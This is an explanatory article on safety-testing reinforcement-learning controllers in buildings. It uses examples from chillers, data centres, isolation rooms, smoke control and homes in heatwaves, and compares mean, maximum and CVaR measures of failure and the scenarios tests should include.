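# Testing learned controllers in safety-critical building systems under worst-case conditions

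## What do learned controllers do in buildings, and which failures are dangerous?

A learned controller is a control rule derived from data or simulated trial and error rather than written by an engineer. In buildings, most learned controllers run heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) or cool data centres. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning (RL), in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that raise its total score. The usual goal is to use less energy without making anyone uncomfortable, and developers tend to report averages, such as the energy saved over a season.

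Safety testing examines how a controller behaves in rare conditions that average performance can hide, such as a heatwave, a failed sensor or a stuck damper. The severity of a failure depends on the equipment being controlled. An office that is three degrees too warm for an afternoon generates complaints, while a hospital isolation room that loses its negative pressure for that long can expose staff and other patients to tuberculosis.

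### One control step in a chiller plant

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water. Pumps send the cold water through the building, where it absorbs heat from the air before returning to the chiller. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for a simulated plant with two chillers, using five-minute control steps.

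At each step, the policy receives sensor readings, which RL researchers call the state. These include the building temperature, the chillers' power draw and the number of chillers running. The policy is a function that turns the state into actions. For each chiller, it returns an on/off command and a target water temperature, or setpoint, between 38 and 46 °F (about 3 to 8 °C). Separate local controllers elsewhere in the building then use the cold water to bring the air to their own setpoints.

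Most of those local controllers are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops. A PID loop sets a valve or damper based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) point out in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that HVAC engineers normally leave out the derivative term because the plant is too slow to need it.

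The room responds last. The simplest model of it has one equation:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

Here *T* is the room temperature, *R* the resistance of the walls to heat flow, *C* the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and *Q* the heat from people, machines, sun and heating, minus the heat removed by cooling. The product *RC* is the time constant, the time the room takes to get about 63% of the way to its new equilibrium. Damavandi and colleagues give the example of a room with a time constant of 90 minutes and a delay of three minutes. A policy controlling that room in five-minute steps would make about eighteen more decisions before the room had shown 63% of its response to the first one, so mistakes take a while to appear and to undo.

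After each step the training software computes a reward. With the weights that Wong and colleagues settled on, it is

$$r = 30\,h^5 - 25\cdot\mathbb{1}(n \neq 1) + 4\,p^2 - 2\,c^2$$

*h* runs from 0, when only one chiller has ever run, to 1, when both have run equally long. The second term penalizes any number *n* of running chillers other than one. *p* falls from 1 towards 0 as power use rises. *c* is the number of degrees by which the temperature lies outside 53 to 57 °F, a band the researchers set narrower than the permitted 50 to 60 °F to leave a margin.

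With these weights, the temperature penalty reaches 30, the maximum reward per step for sharing wear evenly, when *c* is about 3.9 degrees. The building is then at about 61 °F, a degree outside the permitted range, which the formula penalizes but does not forbid.

Each training episode here lasts twelve simulated hours, or 144 steps, and the simulator then restarts with different weather. Over many episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

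Some of the learned policies would have been dangerous in a real plant. One standard RL algorithm produced a policy that switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, which damages them. A version with two cooperating policies sometimes ran no chiller at all, which saved energy but let the building overheat. In the researchers' preferred design, a slower policy chose which chillers ran and a faster one chose the setpoints. This design kept each chiller running for hours at a time.

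### Rules, models and trial and error

Learned controllers usually replace or supervise rule-based ones. The baseline controller in Wong and colleagues' study starts another chiller if the building stays above its upper limit for ten minutes, and stops one if the building stays below its lower limit for fifteen. Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar rule for a ventilation damper, which is 45% open up to 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 70% open up to 900, and fully open above that. The thresholds are 100 parts per million lower when carbon dioxide is falling, so that the damper does not flutter. In the building that used this rule, carbon dioxide still peaked at 1,046 parts per million, briefly over the Danish workplace threshold of 1,000. But anyone can read the rule and work out the damper position at 2,000 parts per million, a level that the building never reached, whereas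 nobody can do that by reading the weights of a neural network.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the main alternative to both. At every step it uses a model *f* of the building to plan the next *N* steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \text{cost}(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; T_{\text{low}} \le T_k \le T_{\text{up}}$$

The planner applies only the first action, $u_0$, then takes new measurements and plans again. In this form, the temperature limits are constraints on the plan, so the planner rejects any plan that would break them. This protection depends on how accurate the model and forecasts are, and someone has to build a model for each building.

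An RL policy needs no planning while it runs, but developers nearly always need a model of the building to train it. Experiments on an occupied building are costly, so they train the policy in a simulator instead.

### Setpoints or valves

What a policy can break depends heavily on where it connects to the plant. Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. A policy can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop and drive the actuator directly, share the work with MPC, or send setpoints and schedules to the loops below it. The last is called supervisory control, while driving valves, fans and dampers is direct control. The chiller policies above did some of both, since they chose water temperatures and also switched machines on and off.

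Under supervisory control, the worst command a learned controller can send is the worst setpoint in the allowed range, and a conventional loop still carries it out. This is an advantage, but the loop can also cause problems. Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heating loop that stayed active overnight while the plant was off. For eight hours the loop accumulated an error it could not correct. When the plant restarted, the accumulated error held the valve fully open and the room overshot its target by more than 6 K. This effect is called integral windup, and standard protection against it kept the overshoot below 0.5 K. A learned supervisor that shuts plant down at hours nobody planned for could cause the same overshoot in any loop without this protection, even while sending only setpoints that look reasonable.

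Direct control removes that layer. In one direct controller that the review describes, a policy runs an air-handling unit, and a separate fixed rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The rule is a safety layer, which checks the policy's actions before they reach the equipment.

### Six systems where failure does harm

A building system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or destroy equipment they depend on. The time between failure and harm determines whether an operator or a fallback controller (the conventional one that takes over when the learned one is off) can still help. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary by building.

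| System | What the controls must hold | Harm | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | Air or liquid temperature at the servers | Shutdown or damage, loss of services | Minutes |
| Hospital isolation room | Pressure below that of the corridor; air changes | Airborne infection | None once containment fails |
| Laboratory exhaust | Inward airflow at the hood; air changes in the room | Toxic or flammable vapour | Seconds at the hood, minutes in the room |
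| Smoke control | Pressure differences across doors and floors | Smoke in escape routes | Minutes |
| Lifts | Car speed, position and doors; choice of car | Injury, entrapment, smoke movement | Seconds for a moving car |
| Home of a vulnerable person in a heatwave | Indoor temperature and humidity | Heat illness, death | Hours to days |

#### Data centres

The room equation shows why data centres have so little time to respond when cooling fails. In a hall with 1 MW of servers and 4,000 cubic metres of air, the air weighs about 4,800 kg and needs 4.8 MJ to warm by one kelvin. If cooling stops while the servers keep running, the air warms by about 0.2 K every second. A real hall warms more slowly because racks, floors and cold water left in the pipes absorb much of the heat. But the time to respond is still only minutes, so a policy that acts every five minutes might make only one or two decisions.

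ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes the temperature and humidity limits that the data center industry uses. Its technical FAQ refers readers to the fifth edition of *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* for the recommended and allowable ranges. According to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*, ASHRAE considers the recommended range optimal, but equipment should still function in the broader allowable range. Secondary sources confuse the two. Dataconomy's *What are temperature and humidity guidelines for data centers* (2025) lists 15 to 32 °C for class A1, which covers most enterprise servers, and 5 to 45 °C for class A4 as recommended ranges, but ranges that wide are almost certainly the allowable ones. A tester who uses the wrong range will count harmless drift as failure or miss a real failure.

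The right limit also changes with the hardware. Data Center Knowledge reports that the 2021 guidelines added a class, H1, for dense air-cooled servers that need a narrower range of supply temperatures. Data Center Dynamics' *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines* describes newer classes for liquid cooling. A controller that passed its tests last year may be using the wrong limit after a server upgrade.

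#### Isolation rooms and laboratories

An isolation room for airborne infection keeps its air in by extracting more than it supplies, so that air leaks inwards under the door. *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), includes tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox among these infections. Rooms for patients whose immune systems have failed need the opposite airflow, with clean air flowing outwards to protect them from mould spores such as *Aspergillus*. CDC lists faulty ventilation among the sources of contamination. Reported death rates among leukaemia patients who develop *Aspergillus* infection range from 13% to 80%.

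Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms* (2023) gives the American minimum as 12 air changes an hour and a pressure at least 2.5 Pa below the surroundings. Some pressure monitors cannot accurately measure a difference that small. Passing lifts and outside doors can disturb it, so hospitals generally keep rooms 12.5 Pa below the surroundings. If a controller's reward penalises energy use and its limit is 2.5 Pa, it can increase its reward by removing the extra 10 Pa, even though that margin protects against disturbances that may never have occurred in training.

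Opening the door removes the pressure difference at once, before a controller can react. After that, safety depends on how fast the ventilation clears the air. In a well-mixed room with *n* air changes an hour, the share of contaminant left after *t* hours is $e^{-nt}$. Removing 99% takes $\ln(100)/n$ hours, which is 23 minutes at 12 air changes, matching the CDC's published table, and 46 minutes at 6. Staff are supposed to keep their respirators on in an empty isolation room until that time has passed. If a controller halves the airflow from 12 to 6 air changes when the patient leaves, and a nurse enters without a respirator after the usual 23 minutes, a tenth of the contaminant is still there, ten times what the nurse expects. The temperature sensors would show nothing unusual.

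The Curry International Tuberculosis Center advises against variable-air-volume systems in these rooms altogether because such systems change the airflow to suit the temperature, which is also a large part of what learned HVAC controllers do.

ASHRAE (2025), in an addendum to the 2021 edition of Standard 170 on health-care ventilation, requires designated rooms to keep their pressure relationships in all modes of HVAC operation, apart from exceptions noted in its tables. The design must allow for clogged filters and for lower airflow in the heating season. ACHR News' *ANSI/ASHRAE Standard 170-2017* reported that an earlier edition already prohibited controls that change the pressure relationship between spaces. ASHE (2025), the hospital engineers' society that co-publishes the standard, lists optional natural ventilation among the changes in the current 2025 edition. That edition also states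 room by room whether airflow may be reduced while a space is empty. In corrected table rows that ASHRAE (2026) issued in April, pharmacy areas and sterile storage both need positive pressure, but only pharmacy areas may reduce airflow when empty. A learned controller would need that table as a hard limit on its actions, because it could not learn the difference from temperature data.

Laboratory exhaust protects the person at the bench. A fume hood draws air inwards past the worker, and the room ventilation dilutes whatever escapes. For laboratories in health-care buildings, the same ASHRAE addendum permits fewer air changes than the listed minimum only if a hazard assessment finds either that exposure stays acceptable at the lower rate, or that live measurements of the contaminants, or of a suitable surrogate, control the airflow. A learned controller fits most naturally under the second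 condition, but safety then depends on a sensor that may not respond to a spilled chemical.

#### Smoke control and lifts

Smoke causes most deaths in fires. A smoke-control system uses fans and dampers to keep it out of stairwells and other escape routes, for instance by extracting air from the burning floor while pressurising the floors above and below. ASHRAE's handbook chapter *Fire and Smoke Control* gives figures for the pressures that move smoke. In a building 200 feet (61 m) tall, with 0 °F outside and 70 °F inside, the buoyancy of warm air in a shaft produces a pressure difference of up to about 55 Pa. A fire at nearly 800 °C produces about 13 Pa at 5 feet above the level where inside and outside pressures balance, so cold weather can push smoke harder than the fire does.

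Too much pressure is also dangerous, because people have to be able to open the doors. A pressure difference of 55 Pa across a two-square-metre door produces a force of 110 N. A person at the handle must overcome roughly half of that, plus the resistance of the door closer. The handbook refers engineers to NFPA 92, the US National Fire Protection Association's smoke-control standard, for design requirements.

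An HVAC controller can do harm in a fire even if it was never meant to control smoke. Fans that keep running can force smoke through the ducts, so HVAC systems either shut down in a fire or switch to a smoke-control mode. A learned controller must therefore give up control when the alarm sounds. Testers will also struggle to find a failure rate to compare it with. US fire data show that sprinklers operate and control the fire in 88% of fires large enough to set them off, but ASHRAE notes that comparable figures for smoke control generally do not exist.

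Lifts have two separate control problems. One is moving a car safely, which involves speed, braking and door locks. Dedicated safety devices protect this function, and in North America the elevator code ASME A17.1 sets the requirements. The other is dispatching, which means choosing which car answers each call. A poor dispatcher normally only wastes people's time, but it can be dangerous in a fire, because a moving car acts like a loose piston in its shaft and can pull smoke into a lobby that fans are meant to keep clear.

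#### Homes in a heatwave

If the cooling in a home fails or a controller turns it down, the room temperature settles at $T = T_{\text{out}} + RQ$. People, appliances and sunshine add heat, so the room ends up hotter than outdoors, and better insulation widens the gap. The room takes hours to heat up, and a heavy building that never cools overnight can keep getting hotter for days, so there is time to help if anyone is watching. An old or ill person living alone may not notice the heat or may be unable to act.

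The limits that designers put into controllers are of little use for identifying dangerous failures. Damavandi and colleagues give 24 °C as the conventional summer setpoint under ASHRAE's comfort standard, but a tester can infer little from a comfort target about the temperature at which a frail person is in danger. The common reward in their review multiplies energy use by the current electricity price. Where prices peak on hot afternoons, that reward favours less cooling during the hours when a vulnerable resident needs more.

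### Where learned controllers run today

Most published work on learned control in buildings concerns ordinary heating and cooling, and most of that has been tested only in simulation. Damavandi and colleagues cite an older review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of reinforcement learning (RL) studies on building control had reached a real building. Work on homes also focuses on ordinary heating and cooling. Wong and colleagues mention an RL controller for multi-zone houses that had 79% fewer comfort violations than a simpler RL method, but this doesn't show whether it would keep people safe in a heatwave.

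Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* that operators of very large data centres have used learned models to tune cooling setpoints. Yet of the 28 control studies they coded, 18 relied on simulation alone and five used physical hardware or a working facility. These counts are a rough guide to cooling, because a single coder worked from abstracts and some of the studies concern scheduling computing jobs.

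It is unclear whether anyone runs a learned controller in isolation rooms or laboratory exhaust systems. In related work, *Data-driven control of COVID-19 in buildings* (Hosseinloo, Nabi and Hosoi, 2022) used RL to find an airflow pattern that limits the spread of infection in a room. Engineers would then place vents and fans to reproduce the pattern. RL is a design aid here, and a person can inspect the design before the room is used. Lift dispatching was an early test problem for RL in simulation in the 1990s, but it is also unclear how many working lifts now use learned dispatchers.

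A brief search for learned smoke control found no examples. It returned work on evacuation routes, which is a different problem. *Deep Q-Learning with Q-Matrix Transfer Learning for Novel Fire Evacuation Environment* (Sharma, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) represents a building as a graph of rooms and trains a policy to move people to the exits while a simulated fire spreads. Its largest test used a university building with 91 rooms and 8,281 possible moves. *Fire Evacuation Path Planning* is related work. Sharma and colleagues' policy chooses where people should go next and does not control fans or dampers, so even a perfect score in that simulation would not show whether a learned controller can keep a stairwell free of smoke.

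## Why can a controller with good average results be unsafe?

A controller can have a good average despite a short, dangerous failure, because many small gains at other times can offset it. In Wong and colleagues' chiller study, for example, a policy with a high total reward may have held the temperature throughout, or it may have let the building overheat for a while and made up the lost reward through even chiller wear and low power use. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to measure how bad the worst moments were, how long they lasted and how often they occurred.

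### The usual headline measures

Studies of learned building controllers usually lead with mean reward, energy saved or total Kelvin-hours.

Mean reward, the average score per step or the total per episode, can combine different goals, such as comfort and energy use, in one number. *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, 2025) compares two learned controllers with a fixed schedule in a simulated building. Over two weeks in July, the schedule scored −167.5 and the learned controllers scored −119.2 and −115.2, which is clearly better on this measure. But the paper doesn't separately report how long temperatures were outside the comfort range or how far outside it they went at most, so a reader can't tell whether the rooms became more comfortable or whether energy savings outweighed warmer rooms in the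 score.

Energy saved is the reduction in energy use compared with a baseline controller, usually given as a percentage. On its own, it does not measure safety, because switching everything off would save the most energy.

Total Kelvin-hours measure the temperature violations alone. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compute them as

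$$c_k = \max(0,\,L_k - T_k) + \max(0,\,T_k - U_k), \qquad C = \Delta t \sum_k c_k$$

Here $T_k$ is the room temperature at step *k*, $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the lower and upper limits, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The formula counts only how far the temperature is outside the limits, so the total depends heavily on where they are set. Liebeskind and colleagues centred theirs on 22.5 °C and varied the half-width for occupied hours between 0.5 and 3 K. A room at 26 °C is therefore 3 K too warm under the tightest limits and 0.5 K too warm under the loosest. Their comparison is fair because every controller had the same limits, but Kelvin-hours from studies with different limits are not comparable. The formula also adds Kelvin-hours of cold to those of heat, and a tester should separate the two if only heat is dangerous.

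Other measures describe severity more directly. The largest excess is the furthest the temperature went beyond its limit, and the longest continuous violation is the longest time it stayed beyond it. The share of episodes with any violation shows how often the temperature passed its limit, however slightly. Quantiles rank the outcomes, so 95% of days are no worse than the 95th percentile.

### Two controllers with the same total

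Suppose two controllers each run a building for 100 days. Controller A constantly exceeds the upper limit by 0.05 K. Controller B stays within the limit except on one day, when it exceeds the limit by 10 K for 12 hours.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Total violation | 120 K h | 120 K h |
| Mean violation per day | 1.2 K h | 1.2 K h |
| Share of days with any violation | 100% | 1% |
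| Share of time outside the limit | 100% | 0.5% |
| Longest continuous violation | 2,400 h | 12 h |
| 95th percentile of daily violation | 1.2 K h | 0 K h |
| Mean of the worst five days | 1.2 K h | 24 K h |
| Largest excess | 0.05 K | 10 K |

A's excess is smaller than the error of an ordinary room sensor, so nobody would notice it. B's excess would matter almost anywhere. Ten more degrees would take a data centre from 27 °C, the top of the recommended range, to 37 °C, which is above the 32 °C allowable limit for class A1 servers. During a heatwave, twelve hours at ten degrees above a sensible limit could kill a frail person at home.

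The total and the mean don't distinguish the two controllers. Four other rows in the table, including the longest continuous violation, make A look worse than B, even though A is harmless. Adding a count of violations to a report's headline average may therefore mislead readers more than the average alone. Only the largest excess and the mean of the worst five days show that B is dangerous.

The total fails because it treats 10 K for one hour and 1 K for ten hours as equal, although harm usually grows faster than the excess. Squaring the excess before summing partly corrects this. A then scores 0.05² × 2,400 = 6 and B scores 10² × 12 = 1,200.

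### Conditional value at risk

The mean of the worst five days in the table is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. To calculate it, a tester sorts the days by severity and averages the worst 5%, or whatever fraction the tester has chosen. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

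*C* is the cost of one case, such as a day's Kelvin-hours, and α is the fraction of cases, counted from the worst, that CVaR averages over. $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile function, the cost that a fraction *u* of the cases do not exceed. The integral adds up the quantiles in the worst fraction, and dividing by α gives their average. CVaR equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α shrinks towards zero.

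Some authors specify the tail by its size (5%) and others by the share of cases outside it (95%), so a report should state in words which fraction of cases was averaged.

*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) uses a shorter definition, the average of all outcomes at or above the quantile, $E[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)]$. The two definitions agree when the cost distribution is continuous, but they can differ widely when most days have no violation, which is common in buildings. Controller B's 95th percentile is zero, and all 100 of its days have costs at or above zero, so the shorter definition averages every day and gives 1.2 K h instead of 24 K h.

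Another shortcut assumes that daily violations follow a bell curve. CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. Yang warns that this can underestimate the danger. For controller B, whose standard deviation is 11.9 K h, the shortcut gives 26 K h for the worst 5%, close to the true 24 K h, but only 33 K h for the worst 1%, where the true value is 120 K h.

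#### Why a quantile is not enough

A quantile does not reflect how extreme the values beyond it are. The 95th percentile of B's days would still be zero if the bad day had reached 50 K. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses CVaR partly because it distinguishes between events in the tail. CVaR is also "coherent", meaning it satisfies a set of consistency rules. Under one of these rules, sub-additivity, the risk of two things together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

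A quantile can be zero for every zone in a building and still be large for the whole building. If two independent zones each have a 4% chance per day of a 100 K h failure, the 95th percentile is zero for each zone, so a tester who checks that percentile one zone at a time finds nothing. The chance that at least one zone fails is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile for the whole building is 100 K h. The average over the worst 5% of days (CVaR) is 80 K h per zone and about 103 K h for the building, so a tester using it would find the problem at either level.

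#### The length of a case

CVaR also depends on what counts as one case. If the tester treats all 100 days as a single episode, A and B both total 120 K h per episode. If B has one bad day in every 100, all its episodes have the same total, so the average of the worst 5% of episodes equals the ordinary mean and CVaR does not reveal the bad day.

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies CVaR to operating periods instead of accumulated totals, to control how often bad periods occur and how severe they are. For buildings, the period should roughly match the time in which harm occurs, perhaps a day for a home in a heatwave and a few minutes for a data hall. Rolling windows are safer than calendar days, which would split a failure that runs past midnight into two milder ones.

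### Policies that meet a limit on average

Some RL methods include an explicit safety limit, but they usually apply it to the expected cost, the average over many episodes. A policy can therefore meet the limit on average and still exceed it in most episodes, as a small example from Yang shows. The policy decides twice per episode whether to move or stay. Each move adds one point of reward and one of cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 1.8. The best policy under this limit moves 90% of the time, which gives an expected cost of exactly 1.8. But it moves twice in 81% of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 2.

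Tetteh and Fleming measured how many safety violations trained policies commit in their worst episodes. They tested five standard safe-RL algorithms on three simulated tasks where a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards. Each episode had a budget of 25 violations, and each trained policy ran for 100 episodes. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

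This is weaker evidence against averages than it first appears, because eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the budget on average. A tester who checked only the mean would have rejected them anyway. Only the ninth fits the paper's title. It averaged 19 violations, comfortably within budget, but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. It also performed poorly, with a return of 2.9 on a task where three of the other algorithms scored about 25.

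The gap between average and worst-case results may be smaller in buildings, at least in existing simulations. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in CityLearn, a building-energy simulator, with random power cuts. For the controller trained on the average penalty, the monthly penalty for temperature errors averaged 773 overall and 861 in the worst 5% of months, only 11% more. Power cuts took up roughly a tenth of the time steps, so nearly every month contained some, which probably made the monthly totals similar. Scoring by the day, or including rarer and harsher faults, could widen the gap considerably.

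### What two building benchmarks reward

#### The Sinergym comparison

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) compares three RL algorithms with rule-based control in an office and a data centre, each in three climates. It uses Sinergym, a framework for training RL controllers in building simulations. The algorithms are now several years old, but the study shows clearly how the choice of measure changes how the controllers compare.

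In the data centre the permitted range was 18 to 27 °C. These are the results for the hot climate, averaged over twenty simulated years:

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean power | Time outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (RL) | −1.216 | 24.0 kW | 14.9% |
| Rule-based | −1.282 | 25.6 kW | 0.003% |
| SAC (RL) | −1.299 | 25.5 kW | 13.2% |
| PPO (RL) | −1.363 | 26.9 kW | 6.7% |

TD3 has the best reward but also spends the most time outside the range, about 1,300 hours a year. The rule-based controller is outside it 0.003% of the time, which is a single 15-minute step.

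The reward explains how TD3 can have a good average result and still be unsafe. It gives equal weight to scaled power use and scaled temperature excess. The rule-based controller had practically no excess, so its whole penalty of 1.282 came from power, at about 0.05 per kilowatt. At that rate, power use accounts for 1.201 of TD3's 1.216 penalty, and the 1,300 hours outside the range added only 0.015. TD3's power penalty was 0.081 lower than the rule-based controller's, so TD3 had the lower total penalty despite those hours.

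Like controller A, TD3 had frequent but tiny violations. Manjavacas and colleagues plotted the size of the violations and found that TD3 exceeded the upper limit by less than 0.7 °C and never fell below the lower one. They point out that the count alone could suggest critical temperatures, which did not occur. Even at 27.7 °C, the hall would still be well inside the allowable range for class A1 servers.

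The size of the violations favours TD3, but TD3 ran temperatures close to the limit to save power, whereas the rule-based controller kept a margin. Manjavacas and colleagues suggest that a more conservative controller may suit a building whose temperature must stay in range for safety. If the cooling fails, a hall already at 27.7 °C has less time before it overheats than one at 24 °C, and none of the reported measures includes this difference.

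The same kind of check was less reassuring in the office. SAC was the best RL algorithm in the mixed climate, but it let the temperature there rise up to about 1.6 °C above the comfort range and fall up to 2.4 °C below it. It adapted poorly when the range changed for the summer.

#### The Smart Buildings Challenge

Newer benchmarks still rank by averages. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, set out the rules for a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which one policy must control simulated buildings that it has never met. The organisers run each entry in six unseen buildings under weather from five unseen stations, which makes 30 scenarios of 30 days each. Every five minutes the policy receives

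$$r_t = 0.6\,p_t - 0.2\,c_t - 0.2\,e_t$$

where $p_t$ is zero when every occupied zone is comfortable and negative otherwise, $c_t$ is the cost of energy and $e_t$ the carbon emitted. The final score is the size of the average penalty per step, averaged again over all 30 scenarios.

The comfort penalty grows linearly up to 5 K outside the comfort band, then quadratically and without bound, so large excesses are penalized more heavily than they would be in Kelvin-hours. This reduces the effect of averaging but doesn't remove it. For example, if the penalty equals the excess *x* up to 5 K and *x*²/5 above it, controller B's 10 K excess adds 20 points per hour instead of 10, or 240 over its twelve hours. If this happens in only one scenario, the 240 points are averaged over 21,600 scored hours. With constant occupancy, the average comfort penalty rises by 0.011, as much as if every scenario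 had been 0.011 K too warm throughout. Comfort has a weight of 0.6, so the score gets worse by only about 0.007.

Averaging over scenarios can also rank the wrong policy first. Suppose one policy has a penalty of 0.2 in all 30 scenarios, and another has a penalty of 0.1 in 29 of them and 3.0 in the last. The second policy ranks first because its average penalty is 0.197, although its worst penalty is fifteen times the first policy's.

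The comfort penalty weights each zone by the number of people in it. This is sensible for an office competition, and one crowded room in bad condition can dominate an episode. But an overheated server room or medicine store with nobody inside would add nothing to the penalty, and an isolation room with one patient would count for less than a full meeting room.

The rules can still serve their purpose, which is to find policies that save energy and carbon in many different buildings. The organisers don't present the ranking as a safety test, and participants will not control equipment directly in the live trials planned for afterwards. The organisers already calculate a result for every scenario before averaging, so they could publish each entry's worst result beside its mean without running more simulations.

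### The case against worst-case scoring

A maximum depends on which scenarios are tested. Adding a scenario can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a team that tests more thoroughly will tend to report a worse number for the same controller. A raw maximum can also partly reflect the equipment, because some scenarios cause violations under any controller. The simulated house in Liebeskind and colleagues' study has a heat pump but no cooling, and an episode can start with the temperature already outside its limits, so no controller could have kept violations at zero.

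Running a rule-based controller through the same scenarios helps show whether the learned controller is at fault. If the indoor temperature reaches 35 °C under both, the learned controller is probably not to blame. But the occupant is still exposed to 35 °C, so a safety report needs to include the temperature reached as well as the difference between the controllers.

A second objection is that tail scoring can reward excessive caution. McCarthy and colleagues show this in a small maze. A short route carries a penalty of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. A longer route always carries a penalty of 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average penalty is 4.7, which passes a test on the mean. A controller judged on its worst 5% of episodes should take the long route. The standard tail-averse algorithm learned to do so in only 60% of training runs, and in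 30% when guards were rarer. In some of the failed runs, it took neither route and never reached the goal.

In CityLearn, the same algorithm cut the average cost of the worst 5% of months from 861 to 700, below the limit of 720. Its reward, which reflects demand on the power grid, fell from −606 to −1,418. The share of energy demand left unmet during power cuts was also about 8% higher, so by that measure the cautious controller did worse in the emergencies it was supposed to prepare for.

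In the CityLearn result, the replaced controller broke the limit of 720 even on average, so part of the lost reward comes from obeying the limit at all, not from tail scoring. A fairer comparison would start with a controller that met the limit on average and measure how much more reward is lost when the tail requirement is added.

Experiments on robots have produced conflicting results about how much reward is lost by making the worst episodes safer. On a version of one navigation task with shorter episodes, McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm cut the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes from 31 to 10 and lost only about 7% of the reward. On the standard version, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, but the reward collapsed and the worst tenth of episodes stayed far over the cost limit. On two simulated running tasks, however, they brought the worst tenth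 within the limit without such a collapse, sometimes just by lowering the permitted average cost. They suggest that the outcome depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

If that explanation is right, the equipment in a building matters as much as the scoring. A plant with spare cooling capacity can keep a margin for some extra energy. One that already runs at full power on a hot afternoon has no safer action available, and a stricter score can't create one. (How well constrained training works in buildings is a separate question from how to score the result.)

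The third objection is that averages are often the right measure. Slight discomfort in an office is roughly additive, so two mildly warm afternoons are about twice as bad as one, and an operator can reasonably accept some discomfort in exchange for lower bills. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulations, the energy needed to avoid one more Kelvin-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold as they gave comfort more weight. An owner who ranks office controllers by their worst hour would therefore spend a lot on energy to prevent a few complaints.

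### When to use a maximum, a CVaR or a mean

The three objections are strongest when harm is mild and reversible, and much weaker when a single event can injure someone. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the harm occurs.

A maximum is the right measure when crossing a threshold once is enough to do the damage, as when servers reach their shutdown temperature or airflow reverses at an isolation room. The tester has to publish the list of scenarios with the maximum, which means little without it. Adding a duration, such as reporting the highest temperature that lasted at least two minutes, also helps prevent a single faulty sensor reading from determining the result.

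CVaR suits harm that grows with severity and arises from chance, such as heat exposure in homes across many possible summers. It is steadier than a maximum because it averages several bad cases instead of using one, although small tails still take a lot of testing to estimate. The fraction of cases averaged should reflect how rare an unacceptable event is. For a failure that happens on one day in 1,000, an average over the worst 5% of days is a poor measure, because 49 of every 50 days in it are free of the failure.

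A mean is right for energy, routine wear and ordinary comfort, where good and bad days really do offset each other.

Most buildings need all three, and the order matters. If a tester combines them in a weighted sum, enough saved energy can again offset a dangerous excess, as it offset the harmless one in the Sinergym data centre. It is safer to reject every controller that breaks a hard limit in the stated scenarios, compare the rest on the tails of their results, and only then rank them by energy and comfort.

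The studies behind this advice concern temperatures and simulated robots. Applying it to hospital ventilation, smoke control or lifts relies on reasoning about how people come to harm there, not on tests of learned controllers. In an isolation room, for instance, adding up pressure errors over time would be a poor measure, because exceeding the required pressure difference by 10 Pa all night does not undo one minute of air flowing into the corridor. The tester should instead record every reversal of airflow and how long it lasted.

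## Which conditions should the tests include?

The worst result in a test depends on which scenarios the tester chose, so a controller may look safe only because the tests left out conditions such as a heatwave. Weather, power cuts, broken equipment and faulty sensors can each cause a failure, and the most dangerous cases usually combine several of them.

### Weather

Building simulators usually read the weather from a file with one row for each hour of the year. Many studies use a typical-year file, which engineers developed to estimate average energy use. Engineers assemble this file by picking the most typical January, the most typical February and so on from 15 to 30 years of measurements.

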